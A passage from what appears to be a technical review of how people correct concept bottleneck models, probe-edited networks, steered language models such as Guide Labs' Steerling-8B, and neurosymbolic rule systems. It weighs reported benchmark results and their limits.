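Setting p to 1 selects the "present" list. The lists can hold details that the concept's name leaves out, so this design permits leakage. In the basic design, a correction still affects only its own concept. When Park added latent classes to such a model, average accuracy over the correction curve rose from 87.5% to 99.3% on the birds and from 79.1% to 87.2% on CIFAR-10. The comparison may understate how well the basic design can perform, because Park trained it without the random corrections that its inventors used to make it respond better.

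Wrong answers spread through the latent-class model just as correct ones do. Park tested this by flipping each answer with a fixed probability. With one answer in five wrong, the latent-class model lost its advantage, averaging 82.3% on the birds against 83.0% for the ordinary model. Park then changed the formula to allow for a 20% error rate, and the average recovered to 93.7%. An answer that did not fit the others now shifted the class weights only slightly. But Park gave the model the exact error rate. A hospital would have to estimate it, and it would surely differ between easy and hard findings.

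### Missing concepts and unfamiliar inputs

Users may need corrections most on images that differ from the training data, since the model makes more mistakes there. Koh and colleagues tested models that identify bird species on photographs where each species appeared against different backgrounds than in training. Concept bottleneck models misclassified about 48% of these photographs, compared with 63% for a standard network. Koh and colleagues did not test corrections on them.

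The synthetic benchmark by Skirzyński and colleagues comes closer. Its images show two types of fictional robot, and a known rule links a robot's body parts to its type. One relevant part is the foot, which may be pointed or flat. There are ten foot shapes, five pointed and five flat, but only six appear in the training images. The researchers assumed that people labelling those images would list the six shapes as separate concepts and not come up with the category "pointed".

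In the test images, 40% of the robots had one of the four unseen foot shapes. For these robots, all six foot concepts are correctly marked false, so they can't show whether the foot is pointed. With every concept corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the others. When the researchers replaced the six foot concepts with "pointed foot", the figures were 91% and 93%. Overall, the model with six foot shapes was 85.7% accurate after full correction, compared with 88% for a standard network without corrections.

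Skirzyński and colleagues tried three designs that pass extra image information to the label predictor, which could help make up for a missing concept, but none beat the standard network here. The concept embedding model's embeddings did contain information about the shape of unfamiliar feet. A probe, which is a small model trained to read a property from a network's internal activations, could identify these shapes with 99% accuracy if it was trained on robots that had them. Probes trained only on familiar shapes were between 30% and 90% accurate. The label predictor had also learned only from familiar shapes, so it could make little use of this information.

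Information that leaks past a model's concepts can do harm as well as go unused. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that leading concept-based models fail to improve properly after corrections when the inputs are unlike the training data. The leaked information becomes misleading on such inputs, and correcting the concepts does not remove it. They propose a model that learns to use this information only when the input resembles its training data.

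### What a bottleneck costs

The conditions under which a bottleneck costs no accuracy are fairly strict. Koh and colleagues derived a bound for a simple linear case, in which the label depends on the input only through k concepts. With d inputs, and with noise variances σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the label, the bound for a very large training set is

excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

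Excess error is the part of the error that better training could remove. With ten concepts, 1,000 inputs and a label ten times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most 0.11 / 1.1, or one tenth. This fits the knee results, where a bottleneck model using ten concepts that radiologists use for grading needed only about a quarter of the training data to match a standard network. The derivation assumes that the concepts are complete, so the bound is not guaranteed when they are incomplete.

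Recent concept bottleneck models can still be less accurate than classifiers without a concept layer. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a concept layer on top of CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. Over seven datasets, their model was on average 3.9 points less accurate than a simple classifier trained on CLIP's own features. The gap was 2.0 points on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and 9.5 points on the bird dataset. When they used a general vocabulary of 15,000 concepts and no training images from the target datasets, accuracy on the bird dataset was 36.3%, against 62.3% for CLIP alone. They suggest that this vocabulary lacked the attributes that distinguish bird species.

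Concept bottleneck models also need labels for each concept, and annotating m concepts takes about m times as much work as annotating one. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) note in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers, that fully annotated datasets are rarely available. Many developers therefore ask a language model to propose concepts and use CLIP or a similar model to assign their values.

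Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a flaw in several of these cheaper designs, which they call the linearity problem. The model computes its concept values by multiplying the image features z by a table of weights, W_c. It then computes the label scores by multiplying the concept values by a second table, W_f. But

W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c) z = W z

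so the two steps amount to a single table W applied directly to the image features. If there are enough concepts, training can arrive at nearly the same W whatever the concepts are. Tapli and colleagues replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters and with terms from Roman law, and such models still classified over 85% of images correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet. A person can type a new value into such a layer and the label scores will change, but the concept's name gives no guide to how they should.

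Putting a non-linear step between the image features and the concepts prevents the two tables from merging into one. Tapli and colleagues also narrow the accuracy gap by training the label predictor to imitate a classifier that works directly from the image features. Accuracy then depends on the concept set, but a value may still not represent the concept it is named after.

Training with fewer concept labels can also reduce the benefit of corrections, even when accuracy before corrections is nearly unchanged. Park trained a latent-class model for CIFAR-10 on CLIP features, once with all the concept labels and once with a random 3% of them. Both versions were about 88% accurate without corrections. After 50 corrections in random order, the fully labelled version rose to 89.9%, while the other fell slightly to 87.5%. A label-free design, which learns its concepts from CLIP's similarity scores,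 fell from 86.7% to 77.8% after 50 corrections.

### How a simulated test can flatter

The bird labels make corrections look better than they would be in the field. Crowdworkers who were not bird experts recorded the concepts, and they often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. This removes noise, but it also gives every bird of a species the same "true" values in the test. Correcting all the concepts therefore comes close to giving the model the answer. Even a young or female bird that looks different from most of its species receives the typical values.

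Koh and colleagues acknowledged that their bird results are optimistic for this reason, and because they assume that experts make no mistakes. They also avoided entering values for parts of the bird that the photograph does not show. Later researchers have not always been as careful. Chauhan and colleagues illustrate their method with a photograph of a bird whose wings are closed. Their policy selects wing shape as the concept to ask about because the model cannot infer it from the photograph, but a person could not see it there either.

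The knee labels have a milder version of the problem. Radiologists assessed most of the concepts only in patients who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point in the study, and the researchers filled in zeros for everyone else. Those zeros were based on the absence of arthritis, so a "correction" to zero carries some information about the grade that no one read from the X-ray.

Correcting more concepts can also make a model less accurate if some corrections are wrong, an effect that simulations with error-free corrections don't show. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept, and tested these corrections on the version of their robot model with the right set of concepts. Accuracy was 84.5% with no corrections, 88.6% when the expert could correct one uncertain concept, and 86.0% when the expert could correct all of them. With perfect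 answers, it was about 92% whether the expert could correct one or all. People who make mistakes may therefore do best to correct only the concept that matters most.

The benefit of corrections also depends on which concepts the corrector gets wrong. The researchers had a language model look at the robots and correct the concepts, and like the simulated expert, it was right about 80% of the time. The simulated expert achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, but the language model achieved only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at seeing whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers for that concept alone, the gains were also reversed. A radiologist's average accuracy would therefore be a poor guide to how much her corrections would help. One would need to know how accurate she is on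 the findings that the model gets wrong.

A test can also reveal the answer more directly. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the concept layer with text. One model writes captions for an image, a filter removes class names, and a second model classifies the image from the captions alone. To test what they call human intervention, the researchers took the 20 classes the system most often got wrong and added to each caption the phrase ranked highest for the image's true class. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points on a set of flower photographs, 13.0 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, and 13.8 on the birds.

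The experiment shows that the classifier responds to its captions, but not how much a correction would help. No person took part, and the procedure needs the right answer to choose the phrase and does not check whether the phrase describes the image. The ranking comes from a search for phrases whose removal lowers the classifier's score for the class, so adding them would be expected to raise it. The researchers could have asked people who did not know the class to fix the captions, or added the top phrase of a wrong class to see how easily the system is misled.

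Shi and colleagues included a control of this kind. They raised the value of every concept that the labels marked as present in an image, which increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on the birds. They then shuffled the link between labels and concepts, so that the program raised the same number of values in each image but for the wrong concepts. Accuracy fell to 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on the birds. The gain therefore depends on which concepts the program raises. They also counted the correct predictions that the edits made wrong, which few papers do. On the birds, the correct edits fixed 60.7% of the errors but introduced errors in 9.9% of the predictions that had been right.

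Even this control may not show whether the edits helped through their meaning or by hinting at the class. For the training images, the program that detected concepts searched only for those on the true class's list. If Shi and colleagues labelled the test images the same way, each edit also carried a hint about the class, and shuffling would have destroyed both the hint and the meaning. Searching every image for the concepts of several similar classes would separate the two effects.

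None of these tests examines how the model arrived at a concept value. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a model's evidence for a concept that comes from the part of the image showing it. This share was consistently low, even in models with high accuracy on concepts and labels. A model could judge wing colour partly from the background and still do well in a correction test, because the program overwrites the value regardless of how the model produced it.

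Skirzyński and colleagues used a control to find out why corrections sometimes lower accuracy. When CLIP had labelled the robot concepts, entering the true values for all of them reduced an ordinary model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To test whether a mismatch between CLIP's labels and the true values could explain the drop, the researchers "corrected" the model with its own predictions, rounding each to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount, which points to leakage. The researchers saw the same drop on two real datasets.

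## Concept controls in black-box networks and language models

Most neural networks in use have no concept layer. A hospital, for example, might run a chest X-ray classifier that it lacks the resources to retrain from scratch, and have concept labels for only a small set of X-rays. Laguna and colleagues devised a way for a doctor to enter a finding into such a network.

### Editing through a probe

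Their procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a layer in the middle of the finished network, and train a probe to predict the concepts from that layer's activations.
2. When a person enters a concept value, search for the activations closest to the original ones from which the probe would predict that value.
3. Pass the edited activations through the remaining layers to get a new output.

Suppose the chosen layer has two units, and a knee X-ray gives them the activations (−0.5, 1). The probe for "spur" has weights (2, 1), so its score is 2 × (−0.5) + 1 × 1 = 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The radiologist can see a spur, so the system raises the score to 2, a probability of 0.88. Many pairs of activations would give that score. The nearest pair lies in the direction of the probe's own weights:

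(−0.5, 1) + (2 / 5) × (2, 1) = (0.3, 1.4)

Here 2 is the increase in score that the edit needs, and 5 is 2² + 1².

Now suppose that a single output layer turns the two activations into a score for severe arthritis. If its weights are (1, 0.5), the edit raises that score from 0 to 1. If its weights are (1, −2), the score is −2.5 before the edit and −2.5 after it, because the change in the second unit cancels the change in the first. The radiologist is right in both cases, and the probe is equally accurate in both. For linear layers, with probe weights w and output weights v, the general formula is

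change in output = change in probe score × (v · w) / (w · w)

so an edit has no effect when v · w is zero. A probe can show that the activations contain information about spurs, but not that the later layers use it.

In practice, the search in step 2 minimises λ × concept error + distance moved. A larger λ brings the probe's prediction closer to the value the person entered. The distance term limits how far the activations move, which is prudent because the later layers learned from activations that real images produce and may respond erratically to others. With cross-entropy as the concept error and straight-line distance, a λ of about 3.75 gives the score of 2 in the example, and a λ below about 0.9 leaves the activations unchanged.

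### Training a network to respond to edits

More training may fix a network that does not respond to correct edits. Laguna and colleagues turn their intervenability formula into a training objective. In the version they tested, the early layers and the probe stay fixed. A program enters true concept values, edits the activations to match, and trains the later layers to predict the right label from the edited activations. In the toy network, this might shift the output weights from (1, −2) to (1, −1), and the radiologist's edit would then raise the score from −1.5 to −1.1. Because the early layers do not change, other software that relies on their activations still works.

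All the tests used simulated corrections. On synthetic data in which the concepts contained all the information relevant to the label, corrections helped an ordinary network somewhat and a concept bottleneck model much more. Fine-tuning brought the ordinary network about level with the bottleneck model. The fine-tuned network still responded well to corrections when the labelled set was cut to 0.5% of its original size. On data with incomplete concepts, the ordinary networks did better than the bottleneck model, and fine-tuning increased the benefit of corrections while preserving that advantage.

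The animal photographs came with 85 yes-or-no attributes. The task was easy, and even untuned networks improved when a program corrected their concepts. For CIFAR-10, the language model GPT-3 proposed 143 concepts and CLIP assigned their values. The network was the backbone of Stable Diffusion, an image generator too large for the researchers to retrain as a concept bottleneck model. Fine-tuning again made edits more effective than the alternatives did.

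The chest X-rays were harder. They came from hospitals in Boston and Stanford, with 14 yes-or-no labels taken from radiologists' reports. One label, whether the film shows any finding, was the output, and the other 13 were the concepts. Untuned networks did not respond to corrections, but fine-tuned ones did, and they outperformed the concept bottleneck models. The table shows AUC before any edits, and its chest X-ray columns use the Boston data.

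| Model | Animals | CIFAR-10 | Chest X-rays | Effect of corrections on chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned network | 0.996 | 0.879 | 0.789 | None |
| Fine-tuned network | 0.996 | 0.873 | 0.808 | Clear gain |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.988 | – | 0.765 | Smaller gain |
| Post hoc bottleneck | 0.996 | 0.888 | 0.801 | Slight gain, none, or a loss |

Fine-tuning thus improved the chest X-ray network even when nobody edited anything. The extra labelled films alone do not explain this, because two other ways of fine-tuning on the same films gave 0.785 and 0.773. The tuned network's predicted probabilities also became more accurate. Their Brier score, which measures squared error, fell from 0.444 to 0.314.

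The chest X-ray test is easier than it sounds because the output is whether the film has "no finding". As with the bird labels, the full set of true concept values nearly determines the answer, since any film that shows a fracture has a finding. This makes the failure of the untuned networks more striking. A doctor would expect entering "fracture: yes" to rule out "no finding", but it made no difference in those networks.

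### Post hoc concept bottlenecks

Developers can also turn the finished network into a concept bottleneck model. They keep its early layers, train a probe to predict the concepts from those layers' activations, and then train a new label predictor that receives only the probe's predictions. Two 2023 papers, one by Yuksekgonul and colleagues and one by Oikarinen and colleagues, present such methods and mostly concern edits that apply to every case. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also had people make such edits in a user study. Laguna and colleagues built their own version to test corrections of single cases.

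The result is a strict bottleneck, so an edit cannot be lost as it was in the toy network. The method worked well on the animal data and on the synthetic data with complete concepts. But when the synthetic concepts were incomplete, correct edits made the model worse, and on the chest X-rays they helped little and sometimes did harm.

Laguna and colleagues suspect leakage, which the probe's soft predictions would allow, just as the soft spur value could hide information about calcification. Rare findings may be a second problem, because if the probe seldom gives "fracture" a probability above 0.3, the label predictor has never learned how to use a value of 1.

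Yuksekgonul and colleagues also proposed a version with a residual, an extra path from the activations directly to the label. The residual makes up for missing concepts, but when Laguna and colleagues tried it, edits on the incomplete data still did harm. This is plausible, since an extra path does not stop the label predictor from relying on whatever leaked into the concept values. Before any edits, though, the post hoc bottleneck is almost as accurate as the fine-tuned network.

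### Steering ordinary language models

Language models produce text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers already edit these models' activations with a method close to the probe edit, usually called steering. They compare a model's activations on texts that do and don't express a concept, derive a direction from the difference, and add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model writes.

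*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that, for every model and method tested, steering succeeds more often as its strength increases, then less often because the text becomes oversteered. The useful range of strengths varies widely. For one method, it was over 20 times lower on one model than on two others. Concrete features of style, such as emoji or punctuation, were harder to steer than more abstract concepts.

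Steering a concept also requires finding the right direction in the model's activations, which depends on how researchers extract it. According to *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), hundreds of concepts that seem impossible to steer can be steered after small changes to which tokens and layers the activations are taken from. A failed edit may therefore result from a poor estimate of the direction rather than a limit of the model.

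A direction that steers a model does not necessarily represent a single concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered well towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated task. Nothing about an ordinary language model guarantees that a higher slider setting will give more of the same effect, which is what a user would expect.

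Some developers therefore build the units they want to edit into the model. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes models in which only a few units per layer can be active at once. Nobody assigns these units a meaning in advance, but some turn out to have one. For example, adding a constant to a single unit made a model write about energy. Building in named concepts requires labels, which Sun and colleagues used in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. The company Guide Labs has since taken this approach much further.

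### Steerling-8B: from hidden state to concepts to words

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, in February 2026. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a technical report published that June, explains how it works. The model writes by filling in blank positions in blocks of 64 tokens, and it can fill the positions within a block in any order. For each position, the main part of the network computes a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model would turn this list directly into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

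hidden state = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

Each concept has its own embedding, a fixed list of 4,096 numbers. Two small networks give each concept an activation between 0 and 1, and the first two parts are sums of embeddings weighted by these activations. The residual is what remains. In the finished model, only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active discovered ones contribute at any position.

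The output layer is linear, so each token's score is a sum of contributions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only active known concept is tenant–landlord law, which Guide Labs uses in its demonstrations, and that its activation is 0.2. It contributes 0.4 to the score of the word "lease", the discovered concepts contribute 0.3 and the residual contributes 0.7, for a total of 1.4. If someone raises the activation to 0.9, the concept's contribution rises proportionally, to 1.8, and the total becomes 2.8.

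That calculation holds only if the residual keeps its old value. If the program recomputes the residual as the hidden state minus the concepts, its contribution drops to −0.7 and the total goes back to 1.4. The technical report points out that the residual makes the layer's output identical to its input. Any information in the hidden state can therefore still reach the output, so the concept layer is not a strict bottleneck.

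Two months before the release, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design whose layer had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through concepts. Guide Labs later trained a smaller model with and without the residual. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, levelled off at about 31% without the residual, compared with 36% with it. The company kept the residual and trained the model to depend on it less, partly by randomly leaving it out.

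### Where the concepts come from

The 33,732 known concepts range from broad themes such as sports to narrow topics such as ranked-choice ballot counting, and include matters of tone. Labelling a training set of more than a trillion tokens by hand would be impossible, so an automatic system called Atlas labelled about 11 billion chunks of text. A label marks only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk. The model's own estimate for the chunk therefore combines its activations p at the individual tokens:

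P(concept in chunk) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Two tokens at 0.5 each give 0.75. The training objective compares this figure with the label.

To limit leakage, Guide Labs borrows from independent training. For part of the training, the output layer often receives the recorded labels instead of the predicted concept activations. In a small trial, reducing the share of activations replaced this way to zero early in training lowered the match between concepts and their names from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, as judged by another language model, but did not change benchmark accuracy.

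Guide Labs had people check some of the names. Nine annotators saw lists of words that are unusually common in text with a given label. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and noise in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for names borrowed from similar concepts. So the names are good for the word lists that make sense, but the study covers a tiny part of the library.

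The model also has 101,196 discovered concepts, which it forms without labels to represent what the known ones leave out. People name each discovered concept afterwards from the tokens it promotes most. Examples in Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) include British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. On a measure of coherence computed from the model's representations, most known concepts score between about 0.35 and 0.45 and most discovered ones between 0.20 and 0.30. Users can steer the model with both kinds.

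### Amplifying and suppressing a concept

To amplify a concept, Guide Labs does not simply raise its activation in the concept layer. The program scales the concept's embedding to length 1, multiplies it by a strength γ and adds it to the hidden state at every blank position, in every layer of the main network from a chosen one onward. The same γ would affect some concepts much more than others, so the program calibrates it:

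γ = τ / (largest increase the direction gives any token's score)

A user then sets one number, τ, for all concepts.

Suppression subtracts the direction in the same way and also lowers the scores of related tokens at the output. Plain subtraction has an odd side effect there. Some tokens point away from the concept, so subtracting it promotes them. When Guide Labs suppressed a concept for academic and commercial publishing, "ISBN" and "publisher" became less likely, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The remedy is to subtract only positive contributions:

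new score = old score − s × max(0, contribution)

where s sets the strength of the suppression.

In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested amplification on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, using another language model to score the results. The average score for how strongly the text expressed the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the average quality score fell from 1.633 to 1.371. In the later technical report, both scales run from 0 to 2, and a concept score of 1 means weak or indirect evidence of the concept. If Nguyen used the same scale, the typical steered text was only loosely about its target concept.

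The technical report includes a comparison missing from Nguyen's test: putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. It used 72 random concepts.

| Model and method | Concept score | Quality score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, concept in prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main training, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
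| After further training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The combined score is a harmonic mean, so it is low if either score is low. Steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but the text read worse. Further training raised steering's combined score to the level prompting had reached before that training, though prompting may also have improved since. For someone who only wants text about landlord law, prompting seems to work about as well as steering. Steering has other uses, such as suppressing a topic that the prompt raises.

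The further training was necessary because about a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active in the first version's concept layer, however strongly Guide Labs added their direction. The company says this happened because the model had never encountered such an addition during training. It inserted four short training phases in which a program adds concept directions, and the training objective rewards the model for activating the right concept and producing words that express it. Laguna and colleagues applied a similar idea to X-ray networks.

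In a controlled trial, ordinary further training without these phases raised the concept score from 1.072 to 1.208. Adding the phases raised it only to 1.244 but improved quality from 0.989 to 1.139, so they mainly reduced the damage that edits did to the text. Scores on five general benchmarks hardly changed.

Guide Labs also tried concept edits as a safety measure. In its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), suppressing concepts and steering responses cut the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer from 80% to 29%. This did better than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples, though the fine-tuning was done on a different model, from Meta's LLaMA family. One of the two methods copies the concept activations of the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the prompt. This is closer to overriding the output than correcting the reasoning, because it imposes the activations of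 a chosen answer regardless of how the model reasoned. The post gives no figure for how often the edits also block harmless requests. Guide Labs has since launched Clarity, a platform where users can amplify and suppress concepts in a version of the model trained to follow instructions.

### What "competitive" is compared with

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, calls the model's performance competitive. The comparison is with open models of similar size, and not with the leading models of 2026. These are average scores over seven benchmarks:

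| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 |

The technical report says that Steerling comes within about 10% of these models on average. It trails their mean of 57.8 by 11%, and the best of them by nearly 16 points. Its lead over the two models it beat, both from 2023, comes from a single benchmark of school mathematics problems, on which it scored 44.4 and they scored 13.1 and 17.4. Without that benchmark, Steerling averages 52.9, behind LLaMA2's 54.0 and DeepSeek's 54.6. Steerling had scored only 14.0 on those problems before Guide Labs trained it further on a mixture with more mathematics. The lead is therefore due to the choice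 of training data and is weak evidence about the concept layer.

Training the same network with and without a concept layer is a better way to measure how much the layer reduces performance. Ismail and colleagues did this at three sizes for two types of language model, and average accuracy was nearly the same with the layer as without it. The technical report repeats the comparison with more runs and finds a small drop in performance that does not grow with training compute. However, the largest of these runs used less than 0.5% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B, so the claim that the drop stays the same at full size is an extrapolation. Outsiders cannot easily check it, because Guide Labs released the model without its training code.

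### Do the named concepts drive the output?

Training a model on labelled concepts rewards activations that match the labels, so the model might learn to produce a readable list of concepts while something else determines what it writes.

The linear path removes part of this worry. An active concept adds a known amount to the score of each token, so it affects the output unless that amount is tiny or another part of the sum, such as the residual, offsets it. Guide Labs found that concepts made up 87.6% of the total size of the contributions in the finished model. It also reports that removing the residual from the trained model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the 87.6% counts known and discovered concepts together, so a model that relied mostly on discovered concepts, which people name later, could score just as high.

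Steering the model by adding a concept's direction changes what it writes about, but this effect arises partly in the main network, before the linear path begins. Hewitt's results suggest that a network can process a direction unpredictably there. Ordinary language models, which have no concept layer, also respond to added directions. The concepts that did not respond at first had labels and a linear path like all the others, so those two features were not enough to make the controls work.

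A more direct test would be to take texts for which the model lists a concept as important, set that concept to zero in the concept layer while holding everything else fixed, and count how often the next token changes. Zeroing an unrelated concept would serve as the control. Anyone can run this test with the published weights.

Even a concept that drives the output may be leaky. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The effect of turning this concept down could still be calculated correctly from the model's arithmetic, but a user couldn't predict the full effect from the concept's name.

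*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested whether such edits can correct a language model's mistakes. It used an interface that replaces Steerling-8B's predicted concept activations with chosen values, and it also tried to steer Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary language model. It concluded, in the words of its title, that these methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". The paper describes Steerling's 33,732 concepts as medical, but Guide Labs built them for general text, so the result may partly reflect a poor fit between the concepts and the task.

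The kind of concept may matter as much as the fit. "Bone spur" is either true or false of a particular patient, whereas most of Steerling's known concepts are topics. For the question "Should I put all my savings into one stock?", the concepts that contributed most to part of its answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". Turning these up or down changes how much of the answer is about risk. A user who knows that the model has a drug dose wrong could amplify a concept for medication, but she could enter the correct dose only if the library had a concept for the dose itself.

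## Tests of lasting corrections: edited rules, removed concepts and feedback on reasons

Sometimes a model's inputs are correct but the model uses them wrongly, which leaves a user nothing to correct in any single case. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of hospital readmission. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk, because the asthmatic patients in its training data had received better care. A doctor who inspects an asthmatic patient's record will find that it correctly lists asthma. She could get a more sensible prediction by entering "no asthma", but she would have to enter the same falsehood for every asthmatic patient.

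Correcting a wrong concept value also helps only one case, so a model that mistakes a metal marker for a bone spur will make the same mistake again. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) therefore argue, in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, that single-case edits fix surface errors but leave the flawed reasoning in place.

A lasting correction to a rule, the set of concepts or a pattern learned in training also affects other patients, so a good test has to measure its effect on them.

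### Rules that compute the answer

DeepProbLog is a programming language in which neural networks supply the probabilities of basic facts and a logic program derives the probability of an answer from them. One of its standard examples, in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), adds two handwritten digits. For each image, a network gives a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. A person writes the rule that the sum is Z if the first image shows X, the second shows Y, and Z is X + Y. The program calculates the probability of a particular sum by adding the probabilities of all the digit pairs that produce it.

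The same method works for the knee. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.2 for a spur, 0.9 for narrowing and 0.5 for calcification, and treats the three as independent. The program has one rule:

severe if spur and narrowing

The probability of severe arthritis is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The radiologist thinks the rule is too narrow and adds another:

severe if calcification and narrowing

The new rule alone gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Both rules apply with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09, which the program must subtract to avoid counting it twice, so the new total is 0.18 + 0.45 − 0.09 = 0.54.

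The edit takes effect immediately and needs no retraining. The radiologist can also work out its side effects in advance. An extra rule of this kind can raise a patient's probability but never lower it, and it changes nothing for a patient who certainly has no narrowing. In *DeepProbLog* (2018), the program for adding multi-digit numbers differs from the single-digit one only in its rules, and a digit-reading network supplies the facts in both.

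However, the calculation depends on the accuracy of the facts. A digit network that learns from sums alone may learn a reasoning shortcut, in which its concepts satisfy the rules and produce the correct labels but do not have their intended meanings. A new rule could then give wrong answers.

### Rules that training has to satisfy

Logic Tensor Networks use rules as training targets. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) defines a knowledge base as a set of logical formulas and a "grounding", which maps each symbol to numbers or to a function that computes them. A predicate such as "severe" can be a neural network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how true it is that something is severe.

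Logical connectives become arithmetic operations. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) defines "not a" as 1 − a. The software *LTNtorch* (2024) offers three versions of the other connectives. In the product version, "a and b" is ab, and "a or b" is a + b − ab.

Take the rule "if there is a spur and narrowing, the arthritis is severe". It is equivalent to "either there is not both a spur and narrowing, or the arthritis is severe". Suppose the network gives 0.8 for spur, 0.9 for narrowing and 0.3 for severe. "Spur and narrowing" is then 0.72, its negation is 0.28, and the whole rule is true to the degree

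0.28 + 0.3 − 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.50

Training adjusts the network's weights to raise this number. If it raises "severe" to 0.9, the rule reaches 0.93, as the radiologist intended. But the network can also satisfy the rule by no longer detecting the spur. If training lowers "spur" to 0.1 and leaves "severe" at 0.3, the rule reaches 0.94. Labels for spurs in the training data would discourage this, but the rule alone does not favour the intended solution.

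A new rule also competes with the old ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which applies the method to processes such as loan applications, trains on the loss

loss = 1 − combined truth of all rules

and combines the rules with a formula that gives extra weight to badly satisfied ones. In a common form of that formula, two rules that are true to the degrees 0.9 and 0.5 combine to 0.64, where a plain average would be 0.70. A freshly added rule that the network violates will therefore dominate training at first, possibly at the expense of rules it already satisfied.

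### Asking a network questions, then revising it

In *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, Wagner and Garcez use Logic Tensor Networks to revise networks that are already trained. A user queries the network in logic, sees the degree of truth it returns, and decides whether to accept the answer. If not, the user adds a rule, and further training pushes the network to satisfy it. The user can then repeat the process.

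Their image example uses GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They trained probes for concepts such as "stripes" and "horse family" on 150 pictures of each concept and as many counterexamples. The rule "anything striped in the horse family is a zebra" had a truth value of 0.98 over 3,000 images. In line with this rule, the network classified a quagga, an extinct relative of the zebra with a brown striped coat, as a zebra.

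Wagner and Garcez then added a rule that a striped member of the horse family that is not black and white is not a zebra. Five rounds of training raised the degree to which the network satisfied this rule from 0.09 to 0.94. The truth value of "this quagga is a zebra" fell to 0.08, while that of "this is a striped member of the horse family" stayed at 0.97, so the network satisfied the rule while still recognizing the stripes.

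The rise to 0.94 does not show whether the network still recognises ordinary zebras. An "if–then" rule also counts as true wherever its "if" part is false, so a black-and-white zebra satisfies the new rule whatever the network calls it. Wagner and Garcez do not report the network's accuracy on ordinary zebras or on ImageNet's other classes. The network could now misclassify a zebra photographed in warm evening light, for example.

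Their fairness experiments, on data about income, credit risk and repeat offending, did look for such drawbacks. According to *Neurosymbolic AI and its Taxonomy* (2023), they first trained a network without any fairness rule, then queried it to find which people it treated as similar, and finally trained it with a rule that similar people should get the same result whether or not they belong to a protected group. In the credit example, the rule pairs each risk class of women with a class of men and requires that if a member of one defaults, a member of the other does too.

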